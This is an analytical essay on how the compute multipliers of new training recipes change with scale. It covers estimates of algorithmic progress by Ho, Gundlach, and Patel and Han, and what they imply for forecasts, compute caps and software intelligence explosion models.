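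To test the extrapolation, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter grown model with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fits. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the prediction. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.8 at this budget and 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. They didn't train a standard transformer with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run tests only one of the two curves used to calculate the multiplier. If about 1 nat of reducible loss remained, a multiplier of 1.8 would correspond to a loss difference of about 0.07 nats, so an error of 0.03 nats in the standard transformer's curve would change the multiplier considerably.

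The study's grown model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 22 benchmarks with roughly a twentieth of the compute. Growth can't explain most of that difference in compute, because its multiplier is only 1.8. The two models also differ in training data, optimizer and other parts of the recipe, and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation.

In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, Muon's advantage over Adam stayed constant when models grew only wider, but shrank when they also grew deeper. Qiu and colleagues found a steady multiplier of 1.4, but they used 32 layers at every size, so their result may not carry over to models that also get deeper. The benchmark by Wen and colleagues also used 32 layers throughout, so depth can't explain the decline they found.

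### Costs that grow with scale

In most of these cases, the old recipe wasted a larger share of compute as models grew. The 2020 rule gave large models too little data, and the shortfall was worse for them than for small models. Chen and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Each layer in a standard transformer adds its output to a running signal, which grows with depth, so later layers change it less. Larger models have more layers, so more of their layers have little effect. The boundary operator shrinks the signal back to a standard size so that later layers can have an effect. Growth addresses a different waste, the compute used to run a deep network early in training, when it is still learning simple patterns.

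If the operator helps by making deep layers more effective, its multiplier should stop growing when models get wider but not deeper. Chen and colleagues tested this, and the operator gave a constant gain instead of improving the exponent.

A direct measurement of the waste supports the explanation less well. The measurement decodes the signal after each layer into a prediction and records the depth at which that prediction comes close to the final one. At 10^20 FLOP, this depth was layer 24 in the untied two-pass model and layer 20 in an equally deep network without the operator, as the explanation implies. But adding the operator to an ordinary transformer barely changed the depth, even though it produced a growing multiplier. Growing the core to more than four passes increased the depth without consistently lowering the loss.

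The claim that slope-changing improvements remove a growing waste is also partly true by definition. If a new recipe has a compute multiplier of M over an older one, the older one wastes a share 1 − 1/M of its compute, so the waste grows whenever M grows. The claim predicts something only if researchers can identify the waste before they see the loss curves. They could have done so for the 2020 rule by counting tokens per parameter, but nobody has a comparable measure for mixture-of-experts models.

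Mixture-of-experts models can also produce a steeper curve if the design changes as the budget grows. Under the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues, a model with 4 experts per layer has a multiplier of about 1.4 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.5 at 10^22. If a developer used 4 experts at the smaller budget and 32 at the larger one, the multiplier would rise from 1.4 to 3.5. Most of that rise comes from moving to a design with a better constant, which needs much more memory, but on a plot of loss against compute it would look like a better exponent.

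## Estimating algorithmic progress when gains depend on scale

A compute multiplier compares two recipes at one budget. Estimates of algorithmic progress summarize a whole field over many years in one number, usually the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given loss to halve. That number is the same for small and large models only if improvements change the constant factor and not the scaling exponent. The transformer and the corrected split between parameters and tokens both gave gains that grew with compute. Some of the progress attributed to new ideas in these estimates may therefore come from larger training runs.

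### One rate for 231 models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). For 231 of the models they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and dataset size. They started from the Chinchilla form and let each penalty shrink with time:

L = E + (A/N^a) · e^(−u·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) · e^(−v·(Y − Y₀))

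Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference date. For models with the same N and D, the size penalty shrinks at rate u and the data penalty at rate v.

A shrinking penalty is equivalent to having more data or more parameters. Effective data grow at a rate of v/b a year, so they double every (b/v) · ln 2 years. With invented values of b = 0.04 and v = 0.03, that is about 11 months. Effective parameters follow the same formula, with their own values. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates.

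By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of their preferred formula because their data determined it poorly, but including it made little difference to the halving time. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, while physical training compute grew about a million times.

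*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and a different group of colleagues published in December 2025, puts the gain higher, at about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months. It uses scores on many benchmarks instead of loss. Those scores also reflect post-training, so the two rates measure different things.

### How growing compute can look like new ideas

The time factors in the formula by Ho and colleagues depend on the date but not on the size of the run. A 2020 recipe therefore has the same multiplier over a 2015 recipe at 10^17 FLOP as at 10^23 FLOP. The formula also uses the same exponents a and b for all architectures.

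Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer. With the compute exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer's multiplier over an LSTM grows as C^0.39. If the compute of new models grew fourfold a year, this multiplier would still grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. A regression that gives both architectures the same exponents could attribute much of that growth to the passage of time.

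The preferred model of Ho and colleagues explained about 91 percent of the variation in held-out results. Their three variants with other kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time, typically explained 88 to 91 percent. The data therefore hardly distinguish constant-factor progress from changing exponents. Fitting only non-transformer models could have shown how much progress occurred without transformers, but the interval for the halving time then ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, too wide to be useful.

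The models' dates and sizes are also correlated, since later models used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note in which Parker Whitfill found that correcting for the link between compute and algorithmic efficiency could make the estimated progress ten times smaller. Ho and colleagues themselves warned against the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

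Their estimate for the transformer depends heavily on the form of the fit. They gave transformers a separate constant factor but the same exponents as other networks. In this fit, the architecture lowers the loss by 4.6 percent, which they convert into a compute multiplier of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. These figures imply a compute exponent of only about 0.024, so an error of one percent in the loss changes the multiplier by about half.

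### Testing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They date the gain from 2012 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one part of a modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. The model had 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

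| Older version | Newer version | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | 1.09 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | 1.87 |
| Older learning rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Below 1.05 |

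The optimizer result depends on the batch size. Stochastic gradient descent did very poorly at batches above 128 sequences, so Gundlach and colleagues used batches of 64 and high momentum, as recent work had recommended for it. They found that the gap between the two optimizers changed little with scale, much as Hestness and colleagues found in 2017.

Multiplying the gains from separate ablations overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule. The product of the separate ablation results gave a predicted multiplier of 3.43 for the modern version over the Retro Transformer, but the measured multiplier was 1.33. An old component apparently works worse among modern components than it did in its original model. Papers that introduced an innovation also tended to report larger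 gains for it than later comparisons or these experiments did.

The step from an LSTM to the modern transformer had a multiplier of 6.28 at the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied this by estimates from other research of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product is about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

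### From 29 million parameters to the frontier

To explain the rest, they measured how the gains change with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, using 40 tokens per parameter for every model. For each architecture, they tuned the learning rate at several sizes and used a power law to set it for the other sizes. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats from every curve and fitted power laws to the best results above 10^16 FLOP.

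The modern transformer had a compute exponent of 0.093, the Retro Transformer 0.089 and the LSTM 0.067. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the newer components as constant-factor gains and the switch from LSTMs to transformers as a change of slope. In the fitted lines, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM rises from 6.28 at a loss of 5.3 to 26 at a loss of 4.4, which is consistent with a change of slope over that short range.

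They extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of frontier compute in 2023. The total gain came to 6,930 times, which they divide into three parts:

| Change | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows the 2020 allocation rule | 725 | Extrapolated curves |
| Correcting the allocation | 3.7 | Calculation from the Chinchilla fit |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | Ablations, plus 2 for mixture-of-experts models |

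The first two changes account for 89 percent of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 3. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference.

Nearly all of the 725 comes from extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so extending the transformer curve to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated much further. On these fits, an LSTM would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, which is more than a billion times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

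Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such distances. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, and the multiplier at a loss of 5.3 stayed the same, the multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would be 2.7 times smaller. Better tuning could easily produce such a change. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slopes. A revised version of their paper lowers the total to 3,360, and its sensitivity analysis gives a range from 485 to 35,860.

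The difference between the modern and Retro transformers raises the opposite concern. Their exponents differ by about 4 percent, too little to establish with runs this small. But if the difference were real, the modern components' multiplier would double over seven orders of magnitude of compute, whereas the reconstruction assumes that it stays at 1.33.

The total also depends on which compute budget is used to represent the frontier. The 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but Chinchilla used about 45 times as much in 2022. At Chinchilla's budget, the same two lines would give the modern transformer a multiplier over the LSTM of about 16,000, compared with about 3,600 at the 2023 figure. Both multipliers are how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with the given budget. If the LSTM is the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a transformer matches it with about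 370 times less compute.

There is little independent evidence on the size of the transformer's gain. Extrapolating the curves to the 2017 frontier gives a gain of about 91 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a figure of 60 times that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, who were citing a 2020 comparison of two translation models. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2 times. The constant factor in their model averages over runs of very different sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

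### Different baselines, different growth rates

When exponents differ, even the growth rate of progress depends on the baseline recipe. The next table assumes a developer who keeps the same modern transformer but multiplies its training compute by 4.2 each year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for frontier models. The gain over an LSTM is 6.28 at 10^15 FLOP and grows as C^0.39, where C is training compute. The gain over the Retro Transformer stays constant, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

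| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the Retro Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 FLOP | 550 | 1.33 |
| 3.2 | 10^22 FLOP | 3,300 | 1.33 |
| 6.4 | 10^24 FLOP | 19,500 | 1.33 |

Algorithmic efficiency improves by about 75 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the Retro Transformer. The second figure describes the research better, because the developer invented nothing in those six years. The first is also correct, but it reflects how much compute the developer would need if transformers did not exist.

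Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers. They calculate that the multiplier of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to dense transformers, because they assume a constant factor of 2 for that comparison. Under the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the multiplier of a model with 32 experts would instead grow by about 6 percent a year relative to dense transformers, at the same growth in compute.

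Comparing against an old baseline therefore mixes the gains from new ideas with the growing value of old ones. To measure the pace of new ideas alone, researchers would have to compare each year's recipe with the previous year's at the same compute. They can chain these comparisons only if each one starts at the loss where the previous one ended. The product of multipliers measured on small models would miss the gains that appear only at scale.

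### Data and model changes from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han (2026) came close to such a comparison in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took an openly published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning rate schedule. The datasets begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and end with much larger collections such as Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

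Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured the datasets that most resembled it. They repeated runs with several seeds because these scores are noisier than losses.

At 10^19 FLOP, data improvements had a compute multiplier of 12.0 and model improvements had one of 3.7. The two kinds of gain hardly interacted, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, adding the two effects on the score is equivalent to multiplying their compute multipliers, so the combined multiplier would be about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Data improvements account for a factor of about 1.5 a year and model improvements for about 1.2.

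This is slower than the factor of 2.7 a year estimated by Ho and colleagues, whose method cannot separate better data from better algorithms and so counts both as algorithmic progress. The periods and measures differ, so the gap does not show which figure is wrong. But we would expect a smaller gain in small models if some improvements help large runs more.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable. As models, contexts and computer clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow. Better initialization and normalization placement help keep large runs stable, and faster software makes them practical.

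If this is right, an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure the most valuable effect of these changes. Suppose the 2019 recipe became unstable above 10^22 FLOP and its loss stopped improving. The new recipe's multiplier would be 3.7 at small scale but would grow without limit above 10^22 FLOP. A power law fitted to smaller runs would not predict that the 2019 recipe's loss curve flattens there.

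A study of compute multipliers would also count some algorithmic gains as physical compute. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up a transformer's attention calculation without reducing its standard operation count. A developer can then train with more FLOP in the same time, but the study records only the increase in physical compute. Ho and colleagues similarly noted that they may have understated the transformer's value if it made large investments in compute worthwhile.

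Patel and Han's experiments do not test this explanation, because their largest run was small by current standards. Training models with the 2019 recipe at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP, with settings tuned for that scale, would show whether the recipe falls further behind or stops working.

They also expect the data gains to shrink in larger models. Poor text harms a small model more because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb almost any text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a large run may have to repeat dozens of times. However, another effect would increase the gains at larger scales. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText are enough for runs of up to about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, just above the largest experiment. Beyond that, a developer limited to the 2019 dataset would have to repeat text, and newer datasets would gain an advantage from their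 size alone.

### The laboratories' loss records

Frontier laboratories have run experiments that academic groups cannot afford, but they publish little about them. OpenAI made a rare exception in November 2026 when it released its loss record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards and acknowledged that publishing it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the values, which fall from about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

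The decline was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation group METR, got their two yearly rates of decline by fitting two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. They left out an unreleased internal model, so it does not affect the steeper line.

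Even the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for a new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer divided the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model of GPT-4's ability would have a loss of about 1.01 per token instead of 0.91, and the record would understate progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text.

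Converting the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats into effective compute requires an estimate of the irreducible loss on this code, and OpenAI has not published one. If the record is accurate, then with the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 the fall would correspond to 6 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss were 0.3 nats, 19 times if it were 0.5 and 73 times if it were 0.6.

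Even if we knew that number, we would not know where the effective compute came from. The table shows the middle case, where we assume, for illustration, that the old model used 10^25 FLOP. The loss is 0.76 in every row.

| Explanation | Compute of the new run | Compute multiplier | New exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger run, same recipe | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 0.154 |
| Better constant factor | 10^25 FLOP | 19 at every scale | 0.154 |
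| Steeper curve | 10^25 FLOP | 1 at 10^20, 19 at 10^25 | 0.194 |
| Two years of delayed gains and a larger run | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 at every scale | 0.154 |

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished that OpenAI's plot had training FLOP instead of release dates on the horizontal axis. That would show whether the new run was larger, which would separate the first row from the second and third. It would not distinguish a better constant from a steeper curve, because a single large run gives only one point on its recipe's curve. To distinguish those two, OpenAI would also have to publish losses for small models trained with the old and new recipes.

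The last row corresponds to an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and then use its spare compute for a series of larger runs. At the rate of 2.7 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of improvements give a multiplier of 7.2. A run 2.7 times as large would supply the rest.

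The slow years before 2026 fit this account. OpenAI expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.7 nats, so the irreducible loss should be below 0.68. Given that limit and a Chinchilla exponent, if loss fell from 0.91 nats at METR's earlier rate of 0.022 nats a year, effective compute grew by a factor of at most about 1.9 a year. That is less than the field's estimated gain from better algorithms alone, without counting any growth in physical compute.

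Pretraining can improve while loss stays flat, because a developer can use a better recipe to train an equally good model with less compute. Mowshowitz concludes from the flat loss that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. But without figures for the compute each model used, the record is also consistent with large savings in pretraining.

gw presents the delayed-research account as the explanation that others should have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It requires no change in the exponent, and delays followed by rapid scaling are common in engineering. It also depends on outside guesses about which models shared a pretraining run and how long the runs lasted. A steeper curve could have contributed as well, since two years of research may have included improvements of both kinds.

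Anthropic has released its own loss curve, which also falls over time, and some information about compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Ever larger runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's gains. But this upper limit covers a group of models and doesn't show how much compute each one used, and capabilities also depend on reinforcement learning.

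When multipliers grow with scale, how much of the gain is credited to algorithms and how much to compute also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a new recipe has a multiplier of 2 at 10^21 FLOP and 8 at 10^24, and a developer moves from the old recipe at the smaller budget to the new recipe at the larger one. Effective compute grows by a factor of 8,000. Changing the recipe first attributes a factor of 2 to algorithms and 4,000 to compute, while raising the budget first attributes 8 to algorithms and 1,000 to compute. Ho and colleagues averaged over the possible orders in such cases and credited 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in their models to compute. Kaplan's statement covers later years and a broader measure of capability, so it and their estimate could both be right.

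## What each reading implies for forecasts of effective compute

Forecasts of AI progress usually multiply two growth rates, one for physical training compute and one for algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 4.2 a year for frontier compute, and Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 2.7 a year for efficiency. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, or nearly 190,000-fold in five years. Multiplying them is valid only if the efficiency gain is the same at every level of compute, which requires new recipes to leave the compute exponent g unchanged.

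Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* combines projections of algorithmic progress, investment and hardware to estimate when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), simulates the whole economy. In GATE, effective compute determines which labor tasks AI can automate, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and ignores how improvements vary with the scale of compute. The feedback from output to investment would compound any resulting error. GATE also uses the same unit for training models and running them, although a better optimizer directly saves only training compute.

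Other forecasters convert effective compute into ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute is growing about 15 times a year. Its median forecast is a millionfold gain from software in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. It assumes that each tenfold gain allows three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed, and about 1.2 standard deviations more skill within a profession. The skill figure comes partly from comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed in physical compute as well as in recipe. The post, which its author calls speculative, thus treats a tenfold gain from software the same as one from any other source.

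The efficiency rate is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, which correspond to efficiency gains of about three to four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives gains of 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method. Over five years, a rate of 3 gives a total gain of about 240, and a rate of 20 gives 3.2 million. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Its author doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such a rate, since it would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The essay offers two explanations, better data and gains that grow with scale.

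### One measured multiplier, three forecasts

Suppose researchers measure a compute multiplier of 1.3 for a new recipe at 10^20 FLOP, and a forecaster applies it to a run of 10^26 FLOP. The formula for M(C) implies that the multiplier changes by a factor of (10^6)^(g′/g − 1) over that range. The table shows three cases that all have a multiplier of 1.3 at 10^20 FLOP.

| New recipe's compute exponent | 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
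|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the old one | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 5 percent larger | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 2.59 |
| 5 percent smaller | 1.64 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The largest run therefore has an effective compute of 1.3, 2.6 or 0.65 times 10^26 FLOP. The highest figure is four times the lowest, which is about one year's growth in frontier compute.

Published fits aren't precise enough to distinguish these cases. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the parameter and data exponents each had a standard error of about 6 percent. If those errors were independent, the compute exponent would have a standard error of about 4 percent, and the difference between the compute exponents of two separately fitted recipes would have a standard error of nearly 6 percent. That is more than the 5 percent difference between adjacent rows of the table.

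Multiplying many separately measured improvements compounds the errors in their exponents. If a forecaster combines ten improvements, each with an independent 5 percent error in the ratio of new to old exponent, the combined ratio has an error of about 16 percent. That changes the total multiplier at 10^26 FLOP by a factor of about 9 in either direction. Comparing the complete old recipe with the complete new one avoids this accumulation.

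The downside is also limited, because developers can go back to the old recipe. In the last row of the table, the multiplier falls below 1 at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer who discovers this before the large run can keep the old recipe, which gives a multiplier of 1 rather than 0.65. If all three cases were equally likely, the average multiplier would be about 1.6 for a developer who checks and 1.5 for one who doesn't. Both averages exceed the 1.3 measured in the small experiment, because a 5 percent lower exponent reduces the multiplier by less than a 5 percent higher exponent raises it.

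### What small experiments can find

If multipliers are constant, a single test is enough to measure each one, as *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. A university group could then find improvements as valuable to a frontier laboratory as those the laboratory finds itself, and a forecaster could use the same multiplier for training runs of every size. If multipliers change with scale, researchers need tests at several scales.

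When an advance's multiplier grows with scale, small tests can miss the best ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that this has been the normal pattern. Josephson and colleagues reviewed successive versions of the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models and sorted their innovations into "compute-dependent" advances, which give little benefit or even do harm in small models, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale. Three compute-independent advances, layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, had a combined multiplier of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters. Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 times or more for the compute-dependent group, which includes the transformer, and credits that group with perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain.

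The benefit of multi-query attention became clear only as models grew. It reduces the memory that a transformer needs to look back at earlier tokens, but researchers in 2019 tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. In Josephson's experiments it had a multiplier of 1, meaning no gain in training. But a saving in memory doesn't have to change the loss curve, so this example provides little evidence about scaling exponents.

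Josephson's two groups separate advances by whether small experiments can detect their benefit, not by whether their multipliers change with compute. An advance counts as compute-independent if its benefit appears in small models and then continues or accelerates. A recipe with a multiplier of 1.3 at 10^20 FLOP and 2.6 at 10^26 is therefore compute-independent, even though it improves the exponent.

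The transformer is the leading example of a gain that grows with scale, yet Gundlach and colleagues measured a multiplier of 6.28 over an LSTM in runs of only about 10^15 FLOP. A comment on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes a similar objection, that researchers first developed the paper's three largest advances at tiny scale. The commenter adds that the experiments don't show whether gains depend on compute. The results come from a single model size, so they can't show how a multiplier changes with compute.

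The corrected split between parameters and tokens is a better example of a hidden gain. A single comparison at 10^19 FLOP would not have shown it, but researchers could predict it from many modest runs without first training a frontier model.

Large experiments could also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought argues that even a badly implemented transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today, because it might be 100 times better instead of 1,000 times better. Researchers need less skill and less careful tuning to notice a gain that large. If an idea gives only a 3 percent gain at 10^18 FLOP, as in the middle row of the table, a slightly wrong learning rate can hide it.

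Shrinking multipliers cause the opposite error, in which some ideas do well in small tests but fail at larger scale. According to Epoch AI's essay, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Filtering training data may be one of them. Forethought cites research in which filtering helps at low compute but hurts when compute is high enough, so very large runs do best with no filtering.

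Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a similar limit. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. The multiplier of 30 or more that a forecaster might infer from this wouldn't apply to a developer's largest run, because there is no larger model to learn from. A field that relied heavily on distillation could show rapid progress among small models without any gain at the frontier.

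### Limits on training compute

The three cases also lead to different forecasts of what a limit on training compute would do. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as the proposal assumes, a capped run would have an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP after about 4.2 years. The proposal therefore also includes restrictions on algorithmic research.

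If efficiency gains grow with compute, they would keep a cap on training compute effective for longer. Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' work to put the total gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold, with frontier compute rising over that period. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, which is growth of roughly 1.9 times a year. If progress under the cap continued at that rate, it would be about 7.2 years before a capped run could reach an effective 10^26 FLOP.

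Patel and Han's experiments also gave a rate of about 1.9 times a year, but the match is mostly a coincidence. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whereas Patel and Han compared only transformers. Without the transformer, Forethought's rate would be far lower. So neither figure is a safe guide to progress under a cap. That progress would depend on how many new ideas researchers could still find at that scale.

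A policy that lets compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic research has the opposite problem, because ideas with better scaling exponents become more valuable as training runs grow. In Forethought's *AI 2040* scenario, the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. An idea with an exponent 5 percent larger than the current recipe's and no advantage at 10^26 FLOP would multiply effective compute by 2 at 10^32. An idea that improved on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs would multiply it by more than 200. Forethought expects that as the advantage of such ideas grows, it will be harder to avoid discovering them.

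If multipliers instead shrink as compute grows, a compute cap keeps training runs small enough to benefit from gains that larger runs would lose. The recipe in the last row of the table is worth using under a cap of 10^22 FLOP but not under one of 10^24 FLOP. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore be faster under the lower cap, although the models would be weaker.

A limit could also slow research by leaving less compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Ten times as much labor with the same compute then makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. This bottleneck would exist even if every improvement had a constant multiplier, because researchers would still need compute to find out which ideas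 work.

### AI research on fixed hardware

The largest disagreement about these gains is over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. Those algorithms produce more or better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms, all without new chips. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

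Models of the scenario describe this with a number r, the return to research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If doubling the total research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, r is 1. Each round of improvement arrives faster than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if it is below 1. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's essay.

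Gains that grow with scale inflate the numerator of this fraction. Davidson illustrates the objection with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. Researchers discover the design when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP, and developers later use it at 10^25, where its multiplier is 4. Counting the full factor of 4 as algorithmic progress credits research with a gain that required a thousandfold increase in compute. With fixed hardware, that increase wouldn't happen, so the gain would be smaller and r would be lower.

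In the example, the gain of 1.1 on fixed hardware is the multiplier at 10^20 FLOP. A power law through the two invented points gives a multiplier of about 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which researchers made the discovery. Growth rates are logarithms of these multipliers, so correcting 4 to 1.8 would still cut this innovation's contribution to r by more than half.

The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter calls this a serious problem for existing estimates of r. Models of the explosion count research labor, and sometimes the compute for experiments, but the essay's author knows of none that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. If much of the past gain came from scaling up a few old ideas, fixed hardware would be a bottleneck. The author could imagine automated researchers overcoming it by finding either many constant-factor gains or recipes that scale so much more steeply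 that they help greatly at current compute. But such discoveries are probably hard, or researchers would have made them already.

The same essay gives a reason to raise r. Many estimates assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, but the essay's author now favours tenfold. By the definition above, that alone would about double r. The author nevertheless considers an explosion less likely than before, though still possible, because of the compute bottleneck. Better data could weaken the bottleneck, since much recent progress may have come from data, and nobody knows how much those gains depend on scale.

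### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that the bias exists but expects it to be small for the figures AI companies calculate themselves. He argues from a comparison of recipes one year apart, again with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a new recipe. The 2025 recipe would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

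To find the gain on fixed hardware, the company would run the 2026 recipe with only 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the old recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain is a factor of 2.5. The reported figure was only a third too high, because compute grew by just a factor of 3 between the two models. The growing value of older innovations doesn't affect the comparison. If both recipes use a mixture of experts, for example, its advantage cancels out.

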